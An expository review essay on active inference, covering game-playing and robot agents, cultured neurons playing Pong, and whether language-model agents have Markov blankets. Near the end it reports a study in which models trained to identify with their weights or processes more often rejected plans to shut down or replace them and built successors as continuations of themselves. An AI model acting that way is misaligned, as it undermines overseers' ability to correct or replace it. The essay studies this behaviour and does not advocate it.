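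The assumptions about objects are a better candidate. AXIOM assumes that the world consists of compact objects, that things that look alike behave alike, that motion comes in linear pieces, and that an object interacts mainly with its nearest neighbour. The games fit these assumptions almost perfectly, since their shapes are single-coloured, move smoothly and interact only occasionally. The same team designed the program and the games. BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn about objects from scratch, and they also received smaller versions of the images.

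Two further results support this explanation. Without merging, which lets AXIOM apply what it learned in one place to another, its score falls from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, though it still beats both rivals. In another version, Heins and colleagues set by hand the distance at which objects interact, instead of letting the program learn it, and the mean score rose in nine of the ten games.

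The AXIOM paper names the program's reliance on "engineered" assumptions as its main limitation and leaves more complex games, such as those for the Atari console, to future work. A direct test would compare AXIOM with a deep-learning program that also has objects built in. The paper describes several such programs, including OC-STORM, which gets its objects from a ready-made vision system, but does not run them on the games used to test AXIOM.

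Building in knowledge is a reasonable way to design a program, and people also bring expectations about objects to a new game. AXIOM is good evidence that a few correct assumptions can replace a great deal of data. It also learned things nobody built in, such as how each object moves and which collisions lose points.

AXIOM models a game in terms of objects, so people can inspect and correct the model. When Heins and colleagues changed every colour halfway through a run, AXIOM often treated the recoloured objects as new, and its score fell before recovering. They could prevent the fall in games like Explode by making it identify objects by shape alone, but not in Fruits, where fruit and rocks have the same shape.

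### A game with a hidden rule

Information gain has a clearer benefit in a puzzle from late 2025, part of Friston and colleagues' simulations of artificial reasoning. An agent faces three balls, each red, green or blue, but sees only the one it is looking at. It has to name a colour and then learns whether it was right. If the centre ball is green, the correct answer is green. If the centre ball is red, the answer is the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball.

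The agent knew everything about the game except this rule, and had a list of 81 candidate rules that included the correct one. It looked at balls and named colours to gain as much information as possible about which rule held. It committed to a rule once the odds in favour of that rule passed about nine million to one. It found the rule after 19.4 trials on average when it sought information about the rules and the model's parameters, and after 28.5 when it did not. In one of 64 games, it committed too early and chose a wrong rule.

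Unlike AXIOM, this agent did not have to choose between information and reward, because it did not prefer right answers until it had settled on a rule. This also made it easy to outperform the version without the extra information gain, which had little reason to name one colour rather than another. The feedback is never wrong, so a program could eliminate every rule that the feedback contradicts. If it found the right colour in each trial, it would have one rule left after about ten trials on average.

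The list of 81 rules made the agent's task much easier. There are 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze and choice, and therefore $2^{432}$ ways to mark the whole set right or wrong. Friston and colleagues reduced these to 81 by assuming that the colour of one ball determines which ball to match. They call the method "only a partial solution" to ARC-AGI-3, the challenge that inspired it, because their agent already has a model of the game.

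ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the goal as well as the rules, and some of the games are hidden so that nobody can train on them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three best open-source entries up to the end of June 2026, all of which run on open language or vision-language models. The winner, from Tufa Labs, treats each game as a programming problem and has its language model write and run Python code to explore it. The team found that hand-made tools made the program perform worse, while better base models improved it. AXIOM gets its prior knowledge from its designers, while these entries get theirs from a model's training on text and images, which covers far more kinds of game.

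### Robots

Active inference has also done well on a robotics benchmark made by other researchers. In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025), Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, who also work at VERSES, tested a simulated robot with wheels and an arm on the Habitat benchmark, where it has to move household objects around furnished apartments.

The robot's model has several levels. The top level tracks where the robot and the object are and selects a skill, such as picking up or placing. If a grasp fails, another level tries a different direction of approach. At the bottom level, a controller moves the joints to reduce the difference between their predicted and sensed positions, much as the heater reduced the difference between its belief and its thermometer reading. The controller also passes the arm's prediction errors to the wheels, so the robot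 rolls closer when it can't reach something.

The main competing method, from *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (Gu, Chaplot and colleagues, 2022), trains a separate reinforcement learning program for each skill.

| Task | Active inference | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a house (move five objects) | 72.5% | 71% |
| Prepare groceries (move three objects in or out of an open fridge) | 77% | 64% |
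| Set a table (get a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge) | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The rival needed 100 million training steps for each of its seven skills. Pezzato and colleagues instead tuned their robot's skills by hand over a few episodes, then tested them in apartments the robot had not seen. They wrote each skill as a fixed sequence of goals. To open a drawer, for instance, the robot grips the handle and moves back in a straight line. The robot receives the floor map and the state of the drawers and fridges. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, plans its path.

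The comparison is therefore between hand-written and learned skills, and active inference is only one of the differences. The rival follows its sequence of skills without checking whether each has worked, so the ability to retry may account for much of the gain. A fair test of active inference would require giving an ordinary controller the same skills, map and retries. The grasping is also simplified, since any object within 15 centimetres snaps to the gripper. Gu and colleagues named this as a limitation of their work too.

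De Vries makes a broader engineering case, starting from robot football. RoboCup's organisers want robots to beat the human world champions by mid-century, but de Vries expects that a team of toddlers would beat today's best humanoid robots. Human footballers do not explicitly use control theory or reinforcement learning, so de Vries suggests studying how brains, as physical systems, produce such skill. This is no reason to prefer active inference, however, because footballers do not explicitly calculate free energy either.

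The stronger part of the case is about the conditions robots work in. A robot has to act on time, its sensors report at irregular intervals, and its battery runs down. De Vries proposes dividing the generative model into small parts that exchange messages whenever new data arrive. The robot can stop this process at any moment and act on its current beliefs, and when power is short, those beliefs should get worse gradually instead of failing all at once. This is a sensible reason to try the design, but de Vries gives no benchmark comparisons. The Habitat results do not supply them, because Pezzato and colleagues did not test how their robot copes with a shortage of power or computing time.

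### Picking out what is relevant

In each of these programs, the designers decided in advance what could matter. This avoided what philosophers call the frame problem, or problem of relevance, which is to explain how an agent finds the information that bears on its situation, even a new one, without considering everything else it knows. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) examines a recent claim that active inference has solved this problem. The paper concludes that neither this solution nor earlier ones explain how agents do this, and adds that no other theory in cognitive science has explained it either.

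The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised the problem as an objection to artificial intelligence, and *Framing the Predictive Mind* applies his arguments to predictive processing, the closely related view that the brain works by minimising prediction error. The problem may be worse for this view than for others because predictive processing is meant to explain all of cognition with a single principle, which rules out a separate mechanism for relevance.

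Expected free energy offers a partial answer, since its information term guided where the agent looked in the game with three balls. But it can only rank observations by their effect on possibilities the model already represents. A game might have a switch that, when stepped on, opens a door on the far side of the screen. AXIOM predicts the door's motion from the door itself, its nearest neighbour and the player's latest action, so it can't directly represent the effect of a distant switch. However many components it added, it could still miss the connection unless a designer added the switch to the list of things that can affect a door.

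## Neurons in a dish playing Pong

AXIOM minimises free energy by design, so living neurons are a fairer test of whether anything in nature does. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used the free energy principle to work out how to teach brain cells in a dish to play the video game Pong without rewarding them. Kagan works at the Australian company Cortical Labs, and Friston was a co-author.

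### The game and the feedback

In this version of Pong, a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle up and down one wall to return it. Kagan and colleagues grew cortical cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells, about a million per dish, on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight of the electrodes stimulated the cells to signal where the ball was relative to the paddle. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's vertical position, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. A computer moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip was more active.

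A culture has no appetite, so it is not obvious what would count as a reward. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons minimise free energy, they should change their activity to avoid input they can't predict. They therefore followed each hit with a regular burst of stimulation and each miss with a random one:

| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | All eight together | Chosen at random |
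| Pulses | 100 per second, regular | 5 per second, at random times |
| Voltage | 75 millivolts | 150 millivolts |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a 4-second pause |
| The ball | Continues on its path | Restarts in a random direction |

The theory thus determined the feedback before anyone knew the result. Unlike the derivation for the steam-engine governor, this prediction could have failed.

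### What the cultures learned

Each session lasted 20 minutes. Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes with the last 15, using the average number of hits per rally as the main score.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Sample | Hits per rally over the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 138 | 11 cultures | Rose (t = 10.44) |
| Mouse cells | 101 | 9 cultures | Rose (t = 6.15) |
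| Cells receiving no stimulation | 42 | 20 cultures | No significant rise |
| Chips with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | 6 chips | No significant rise |
| Random noise in a simulation | 38 | 3 random seeds | No significant rise |

In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than all three control groups. They also missed the first ball less often than at the start. The skill was modest, since Kagan and colleagues defined a long rally as one of more than three hits. It did not reliably carry over from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

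The article charts the rally lengths and gives test statistics in the text. Dividing each t value by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size, which is the average change between the two periods divided by the standard deviation of that change. The improvement was about 0.9 for human cultures and 0.6 for mouse cultures. The human cells did worse than the empty chips in the first 5 minutes, so some of their improvement was recovery from a bad start.

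The published p values are very small (about $10^{-19}$ for the human cells), but they appear to be calculated as if every session were independent. Sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another, so the effective sample size is less than 138. If all sessions with the same culture went identically, the t values would fall to about 2.9 for the human cells and 1.8 for the mouse cells, and only the human result would remain significant at the 5% level. The correct values lie between these and the published ones. Kagan and colleagues also did not randomise the experiments or blind the experimenters to the conditions, which they considered unnecessary in such a controlled setting.

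The empty chips control for a different error, in which the software mistakes its own stimulation for neural activity. This sometimes happened during a pilot study, and it could have moved the paddle without any signal from the cells. Kagan and colleagues replaced the faulty filter, and in the main experiment neither the empty chips nor dishes of electrically inactive kidney cells improved.

### Other explanations for the improvement

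A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual stimulation. In a "silent" condition, cultures received no stimulation after a hit, and a miss led to a pause before the ball restarted in a random direction. In a "no feedback" condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. In the last 15 minutes they had the longest rallies relative to their own resting activity, followed by the silent group and then the group without feedback.

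This shows that the consequences of a miss matter, as nearly every theory of learning would predict. It doesn't establish that predictability matters, because the bursts after hits and misses differed in voltage, pulse rate and duration as well as in regularity, and the cultures may have been responding to any of these. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, made a similar point in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* (2022) and called for a detailed account of which stimuli matter.

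Kagan and colleagues themselves describe a mechanism that requires no beliefs or predictions. Rapid firing tends to strengthen the connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit could reinforce the pattern of activity that had just moved the paddle to the right place, in effect working as a reward. The strong random pulses after a miss could disrupt the pattern that had failed. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this may be how neurons minimise free energy, but one could predict the same improvement from this mechanism without the concept of free energy.

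A better test would give the cultures pulses of the same voltage, rate and duration after hits and misses and vary only whether the pattern was fixed or random. If predictability drives the learning, cultures should improve when the random pattern follows misses and get worse when it follows hits.

The silent condition also shows how much the theory's prediction depends on details that Kagan and colleagues left open. They argue that a miss in this condition is still unpredictable, because the ball restarts in a random direction. But the miss also brings several seconds of predictable silence, so one could equally argue that cultures should learn to miss. A generative model would settle which effect counts for more, but Kagan and colleagues left specifying one to future work.

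Kagan and colleagues had no generative model, so they could not calculate free energy. They instead measured the entropy of the neurons' firing, which is highest when a spike is as likely as not in any short interval. The entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random stimulation, as they had predicted. However, this entropy measures how variable the neurons' own responses are, so it differs from surprisal, which measures how improbable an observation is under a model.

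The entropy also depends on how active the neurons are, so Kagan and colleagues divided it by the number of spikes. But with this correction, a culture could score as more "surprised" just because it fired less. If the share of intervals containing a spike falls from 10% to 5%, the entropy falls from 0.47 to 0.29 bits, but the entropy divided by that share rises from 4.7 to 5.7. This effect may explain why the corrected score after a miss was highest in the silent condition, where the cultures learned less than with random stimulation.

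### The dispute about sentience

The article's title says that the neurons exhibit "sentience", a word most people associate with feeling. Thirty neuroscientists and other scholars signed a letter in response, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They objected to the central claim that a single layer of cultured neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour, and called the widespread negative reaction among scientists legitimate.

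In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues denied that they had tried to create a media sensation. They said they had used "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense, as is common in work on the free energy principle, where "surprise" and "belief" also have special meanings. The original article had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They conceded that they had left out some relevant earlier work, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

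The definition makes the claim true but removes most of its interest, because a room heater arguably satisfies it too. Kagan told Scientific American that the cultures show no signs of consciousness. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told the Science Media Centre in 2022 that the work was robust but the result unsurprising, because neurons in the brain learn from sensory input in the same way. Steve Potter's group had already reported goal-directed learning in cultured rat neurons in 2008.

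### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

The Cortical Labs group then tested whether cultures learn Pong faster than computer programs do. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) compared human and mouse cultures with three well-known deep reinforcement learning methods, DQN, A2C and PPO. A culture plays about 70 rallies in 20 minutes, so each program also got 70 rallies per run, with runs from 150 different random settings. In the last three quarters of play, both kinds of culture had more hits per rally than any of the programs, and only the cultures had improved significantly on this measure.

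The result is weak evidence about learning programs in general. DQN and PPO date from 2015 and 2017, and both start with no knowledge of the game and need a lot of practice. All three programs learned to play when Khajehnejad and colleagues gave them 11,000 rallies. The comparison left out methods designed to learn from little data, such as the two that AXIOM was compared with, though Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest testing more efficient methods. They also tried an active inference program, which learned faster than the reinforcement learning programs, but its performance depended heavily on its settings.

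The programs also seem to have received worse information than the neurons did. Khajehnejad and colleagues gave them one of three inputs:

- One version used images, from which a program first had to learn to recognise the ball and paddle.
- Another gave the changes in the ball's and paddle's coordinates between one frame and the next. These show how the two are moving, but not how far apart they are.
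- The version meant to match the cultures' input gave the ball's position in the box and left out the paddle's. The cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is exactly what a player needs to know.

A fair comparison would give a program the relative position as well. The right strategy is then to move towards the ball, and a simple program might well learn to do so within 70 rallies.

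*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) republishes the comparison and adds an analysis of how the cultures' activity changed. The game results are the same, down to the p values, so they do not count as a replication. The work again comes from Cortical Labs and its collaborators. During play, activity at different electrodes became more strongly correlated and less divided into separate clusters, while at rest neither measure changed significantly. But the resting cultures received no stimulation, so the stimulation, rather than learning the game, may explain the difference.

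### Predicting how a culture will learn

Isomura had been studying cultured neurons with a simpler task and a more exact theory. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, again including Friston, wrote down a generative model and used it to predict how cultures of rat neurons would change over many hours.

The task resembles following two conversations at a noisy party. Every second, two hidden sources each switch on or off at random. The neurons receive pulses from 32 electrodes, each of which copies one of the sources every second. Half the electrodes copy source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 otherwise, and the other half do the reverse. A pulse from one of the first 16 electrodes raises the probability that source 1 is on from 50% to 87.5%, and an ideal observer would combine the evidence from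 all 32. The cultures control nothing, so the task tests perception and learning, not action.

Each session had 256 steps, and a culture went through 100 sessions in about 14 hours. Some neurons gradually came to respond mainly to source 1 and others to source 2, an effect that Isomura's group had first reported in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (2015). A drug that blocks a receptor involved in strengthening connections reduced this effect.

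Isomura and colleagues modelled each culture as two units, one for each group of neurons. They had shown earlier that the equations for such a network can be rewritten as the minimisation of variational free energy. A unit's activity then stands for the belief that its source is on, its firing threshold for the prior, and its connection strengths for what it has learned about the electrodes. If x is a unit's activity, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 when an electrode sends a pulse and 0 otherwise, the excitatory part of the connection between them is

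$$W_1 = \ln\frac{m}{1-m}, \qquad m = \frac{\langle x\,o\rangle}{\langle x\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets are averages over time. The number m is the share of the unit's activity that coincides with pulses from that electrode.

They fitted the model to the first 10 sessions and let it run without further data. In 30 experiments on 21 cultures, it predicted the connection strengths up to session 100 with an error below 4% and correctly predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session. The 2025 review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls this the most direct evidence yet that cultured networks perform Bayesian inference.

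The figure for connection strengths is less impressive than it looks. Isomura and colleagues calculated the "observed" strengths from the recorded responses with the formula above, rather than measuring the connections themselves, and used the same formula to calculate the "predicted" strengths from the predicted responses. The formula also gives the strengths that minimise free energy for a given set of responses, so the observed strengths' movement towards lower free energy is partly built into the calculation.

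The prediction of the responses is better evidence, because the electrodes recorded the responses directly. But Isomura and colleagues sorted the neurons into the two groups by their average preference over all 100 sessions, so the model had some information from the sessions it was meant to predict. Every session also used the same sequence of pulses. The article does not report how well a simpler forecast would have done, such as one that assumes the responses stay as they were in session 10.

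They also used drugs to make some cultures more excitable and others less so. Both changes made the cultures worse at separating the sources. Setting the model's prior probability that a source is on to 80% or 20%, instead of the correct 50%, had the same effect on the model. These results fit the idea that firing thresholds represent a prior, but one might expect any drug that upsets a network's balance to interfere with its learning.

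Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the free energy principle can arguably describe any biological data, and that finding a free energy description of a culture is therefore not enough to validate it, so they tested predictions. But their results most directly support the model's learning rule, which combines Hebbian plasticity, in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, with a homeostatic process that keeps the connections from growing without limit. Neuroscientists already knew of both processes and could use the rule without mentioning beliefs. Isomura and colleagues reply that the free energy principle is needed to determine the right balance between the two. One could check this by fitting rules with other balances to the same first 10 sessions and seeing whether they predict the remaining 90 any worse.

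## Language models and the agents built on them

Nobody can read off a culture of neurons what quantity it minimises, if any. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the answer is public because people wrote the training procedure. Developers cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights, billions of numbers, so that it gives a high probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, this training lowers

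$$-\ln p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

which is the surprisal of the text. The model calculates these probabilities directly, without summing over hidden causes, so free energy and surprisal are the same thing here. A language model therefore learns by minimising the quantity at the centre of active inference. It is less clear that it acts to minimise it.

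### Passive prediction

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes language models as atypical active inference agents. It treats the training text as the model's sensory states and the output as its active states. The output affects the world when people publish it, carry out plans that a chatbot suggested, feed it into other software, or pick up ideas from it. Some of the resulting text then enters the training data of a later model. In 2023 this loop was slow, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and weak, because little of one model's effect on the world reached the next model's training data. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons. They predicted that models would then become more self-aware and learn to change the world to match their own predictions.

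To explain the first prediction, they imagine a person who sees only the pictures from dozens of security cameras and wants to find themselves on the screens. Knowing one's own hair colour helps, but waving a hand and seeing who waves is much quicker.

They also argue that active inference makes hallucinations, a model's confident false statements, less surprising. A model in training is like someone overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes between years, places and speakers, with nothing to separate news from fantasy novels. They suggest presenting training documents in a more orderly way and marking text the model itself produced. Both ideas are sensible, though an engineer could arrive at them without active inference.

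In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Friston and colleagues (2024) see a deeper difference between language models and living things. To stay alive, an organism has to use its generative model to capture and control the sensory consequences of its own actions. Its actions also keep testing the model against the world. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this is essential to genuine understanding, and that generative AI lacks it because it learns passively. *Active inference goes to school* makes a similar contrast. An active inference agent's needs make some actions meaningful to it, while a language model only adjusts its weights to reduce its error on the data it receives.

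Kulveit and colleagues reply that the difference is a matter of degree. A language model has no tangible body, but it is embodied in the sense that it interacts with the physical world.

### Acting and learning in current agents

Developers now build agents by placing a language model inside a program called a harness. The model writes a command, the harness runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. A programming agent can check a guess that a line is faulty by changing the line and rerunning the tests, which show within seconds whether the guess was right. In doing so, the agent intervenes on the world to test a belief, which Pezzulo and colleagues said passive models could not do.

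Such agents can work through long tasks. In *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent ran engineering simulations from start to finish with professional software, and succeeded in 16 of 18 runs on six problems. De Vries distinguishes physical AI agents from "offline" AI by their closed loop of perception and action, but a programming agent also has such a loop, even though it has no body.

The agent's weights stay the same while it works, so anything it learns during a task is lost unless it remains in the text the model receives or in a file. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, letting them attempt tasks and adjusting the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A model trained this way has learned from the consequences of its actions, and its training objective has changed from accurate prediction to reward. One can rewrite rewards as preferred observations, as in the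 maze, but that is true of every reinforcement learner.

*The Missing Reward* (2025) argues that active inference could spare developers from designing reward functions for agents that learn from experience. But someone still has to specify the agent's preferences, and in the maze its behaviour depended heavily on the scale of those preferences.

Pezzulo and colleagues' point about needs still applies to agents built on language models. A failed test does not endanger a programming agent in the way that cold endangers a lizard. If understanding requires having something at stake, these agents still lack understanding. This view is close to the enactive one, and success at tasks can't settle it because it is a claim about what understanding is. The claim that language models cannot act and observe the results is true of a model that has been trained only to predict text and answers a single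 prompt, but it is false of these agents.

### Training on text by earlier models

Kulveit and colleagues considered the loop through training the most important. They described three ways to close it, from loosest to tightest: a new model learns from published text that an earlier one wrote, developers train a model on its conversations with users, or a model learns continuously as it is used. They predicted that a model in such a loop would learn to change the world. This is the most distinctive consequence they drew from active inference, so it is worth checking on a small example.

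Suppose people use one of two spellings of a word 60% of the time. Half of all new text comes from people and half from the latest language model, which uses that spelling with probability θ. The next model learns from this mixture, in which the spelling has a frequency of 0.3 + 0.5θ. If the first model uses it 80% of the time, the next three use it 70%, 65% and 62.5% of the time, and later models approach the human figure of 60%. At 60%, the average surprisal of the word's spelling is 0.673 nats.

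A system that also acted to lower its surprisal would use the common spelling more often, because more uniform text is easier to predict. Its average surprisal is lowest when θ is about 82%. The spelling then appears 71% of the time, and the average surprisal falls to 0.638 nats, even though the system now overestimates how common the spelling is.

Ordinary training doesn't find this solution. Let $D_\theta(y)$ be the probability of a text y in data that the model has influenced. The average surprisal L changes with the weights θ in two ways:

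$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln D_\theta(y)\big].$$

The left-hand term improves the predictions for the text as it is. The right-hand term accounts for the model's effect on the text, much as the room heater's rule for action included the effect of its power on its thermometer. Training on a fixed collection of text uses only the left-hand term, so having earlier models' writing in the data is not enough to produce a drive to change the world. Something would also have to favour models whose output makes later text more predictable. Developers could do this by accident, if they kept whichever versions scored best on new data, or deliberately, by reinforcement learning with predictive accuracy as the reward. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction therefore depends on how models are trained and selected,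 as well as on how tight the loop is.

### Candidates for the blanket

Calling a language model an agent behind a Markov blanket requires specifying which system is meant. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) applies the four-way split of states to whole histories, and the table does the same for five candidate systems. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about training depends on the last of these.

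| Candidate | Sensory states | Active states | Internal states | Does the blanket hold by design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Input tokens | Next token | Activations | Yes |
| A conversation | User's messages | Model's replies | Activations, any hidden reasoning | Yes, given the full transcript |
| An agent with tools and memory | Messages, results of commands | Messages, commands | Activations, context, private notes | Only if nothing outside can alter its notes or block its commands |
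| All running copies | All incoming text | All outgoing text | Every copy's activations | Yes, if the copies communicate only through this text |
| Successive generations | Training text | Published output | Weights | No, because developers can change the weights directly |

A forward pass is a single run of the network, from the input text to the next token, and the activations are the numbers the network computes on the way. With fixed weights, the input completely determines the activations, so someone who knows the input can learn nothing more about the outside world from them. The same is true of a pocket calculator's circuits once we know which keys someone pressed.

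A model can name Paris as the capital of France when the prompt doesn't mention Paris, because its weights carry information from the training text. So if we treat the weights as internal states that might have been different, the prompt alone is not a blanket. As with the squirrel that remembers where it buried a nut, the solution is to include past inputs in the blanket, in this case the training text.

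In a conversation, the model's input is its context window, the text it can take into account at once. For the sensor and recorder, the present state of the blanket and its whole history gave opposite answers. The present state and the history coincide for a conversation that fits in the window, because the present input contains the entire history. But the transcript separates the user and the model symmetrically, so it gives no reason to call one the agent and the other the environment. The same is true of two people who know each other only through letters.

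Agents with tools and memory are harder to divide into internal, external, sensory and active states. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), a model can archive or delete blocks of its own context, using a regularly updated list of the blocks. If the context grows past a fixed limit, the harness disables ordinary commands until the agent has made room. If the harness were external, it would be acting directly on the agent's active states, which the four-way split forbids, so the harness has to count as part of the agent.

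Notes in a file raise a similar difficulty. If a colleague can edit the file, it cannot be purely internal. Treating the file as external solves this, but then the agent perceives its own memory through its senses. If the context is internal, an agent that deletes a block of it has an active state that directly changes an internal one. The agent therefore cannot be what Friston and colleagues call a strange particle, even though a room heater can.

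*MarkovSim* builds in a different kind of conditional independence. At set stages of a task, the harness gives the agent a short summary of its progress and keeps the full record in a searchable memory. The remaining work then depends on the past only through the summary and whatever the agent looks up. This separates the past from the future, rather than the agent from its surroundings as a Markov blanket does. The design is meant to keep the context from growing without limit, and it did so in every run.

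Merging the separate blankets of a model's running copies gives them a joint blanket. But given the text that has gone in and out, the copies' activations are independent of one another as well as of everything outside the blanket. Having a joint blanket doesn't show that the copies are a single agent, since two unrelated calculators also have one.

Most of these blankets exist because programmers specified what a program reads and writes. An experiment showing that a model's activations were independent of the user given the transcript would confirm only that the software works as intended. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) notes that a researcher who models an artificial system has to design its Markov blanket and chooses it to suit the purpose. A spreadsheet has a blanket for the same reason as a chatbot, so having one is not evidence of agency and can't be used to choose between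 several candidates that have one.

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask which of these systems a user is talking to. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) distinguishes the model, the system that maintains a conversation, and a particular run of the computation. He argues that describing these mechanisms doesn't determine which one the user is talking to, or whether any of them is a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that one model can behave very differently in different conversations, and that a user can sometimes change its character partway through one. The paper suggests that stable personas, which researchers can partly trace in a model's activations, may help to distinguish individual minds. That criterion depends on a system's behavior and internal workings, which a Markov blanket doesn't specify.

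### Training a self-boundary

Kulveit and colleagues add that the loop through training can produce an agent only if successive models are similar and capable enough to "self-identify" with one another. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides some evidence of how far models meet this condition. Hao and Ho told five open-weight models about another deployment running elsewhere with the same weights, context, goal and preferences. The models called this copy "me" in fewer than 1% of their answers.

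Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to. One version learned that it is its weights, another that it is a single running process, and others that they are a model family, a goal or a set of preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements. Afterwards, Hao and Ho described a plan to end or replace each of these things and asked the models whether they approved.

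| What the model learned to call "I" | Change in how often it rejected a plan to end or replace this | Called an identical copy "me" |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 points | 70% |
| One running process | +52 points | 0% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 39% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 80% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 83% |

The models often became more willing to give up things they had not learned to identify with, and did not become more protective in general. A version that identified with its weights accepted being shut down and deleted 74% of the time if an identical copy took over, but only 18% of the time if an unrelated model did. When Hao and Ho gave such models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

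These results come from answers to written scenarios, and a model might act differently as a working agent. Still, they suggest that self-identification does not simply follow from predicting well, and that a developer can instil it in several incompatible forms without changing where the program's inputs and outputs are. Kulveit and colleagues expected models to become more self-aware as they observed the effects of their actions. Hao and Ho changed the models' self-descriptions with text alone, so their experiment doesn't test that prediction.

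### A question game with exact uncertainty

Kiverstein and colleagues locate agency in how a system chooses its actions. They say that two pendulums on a shared beam perform "mere" active inference, because inferring each other's motion is only an observer's description of what they do. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects among courses of action by their expected free energy. No part of a standard language model calculates expected free energy, but its choices might still resemble those of a system that does, and asking good questions would be one sign of this.

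Dutta and colleagues tested this with a version of Twenty Questions. The computer picks an item at random from a table, and the model asks about one listed attribute at a time until only one item fits the answers. Some tables contained 25 or 100 animals, cars or places with yes-or-no attributes. Others contained 100, 200 or 300 abstract objects that had eight attributes, such as colour and shape, with up to five values each.

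Because the answers are always true and all items are equally likely at first, the player's uncertainty is exactly $\log_2 |C|$ bits, where |C| is the number of items still possible. In one game with 25 places, the player learned that the place was not on the coast, which left 9 possible places and reduced the uncertainty from 4.64 to 3.17 bits.

The best possible player minimises the expected number of remaining questions,

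$$\mathrm{Cost}(C) = \min_a \Big(1 + \sum_o \frac{|C_o|}{|C|}\,\mathrm{Cost}(C_o)\Big),$$

where $C_o$ is the set of items left if question a receives the answer o. The cost is zero once no question can narrow the set further. A computer can solve this equation by working up from the smallest sets. Dutta and colleagues define the planning gap as the average number of extra questions that a model asks compared with this optimal planner.

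Dutta and colleagues tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and xAI's Grok 4. All made steady progress but asked more questions than the optimal planner. The researchers plot how uncertainty falls over a game but don't give the gaps as numbers. If the attributes allowed any split, the optimal planner would need an average of 4.72 yes-or-no questions for 25 items and 6.72 for 100, so one extra question would be an increase of 21% or 15%, respectively.

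The models came out between December 2024 and October 2025, so the gaps may be smaller for current ones. Dutta and colleagues also turned off all tools. An agent that could run code might filter the table exactly, and for small tables it could solve the planner's equation itself. The planner may also have had better information. It works from the full table, while Dutta and colleagues' published prompt template lists the attributes without each item's values. A model that saw only that list would have to guess how many of the 100 cars have a given feature, and some of its extra questions would come from missing information rather than poor planning.

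### What active inference adds to information gain

In this game no answer is preferable to another, so one-step expected free energy ranks the questions by information gain alone. Dutta and colleagues say this, and present active inference as a way to design the part of an agent that gathers information.

Choosing the most informative question each time doesn't always minimize the average number of questions needed. Suppose the target is one of eight items, and one question splits them into two groups of four. If none of the remaining questions divides either group evenly, finding the target takes 3.25 questions on average. A less informative first question, which splits the items into three and five, can lower the average to 3.125 if later questions split those groups more evenly.

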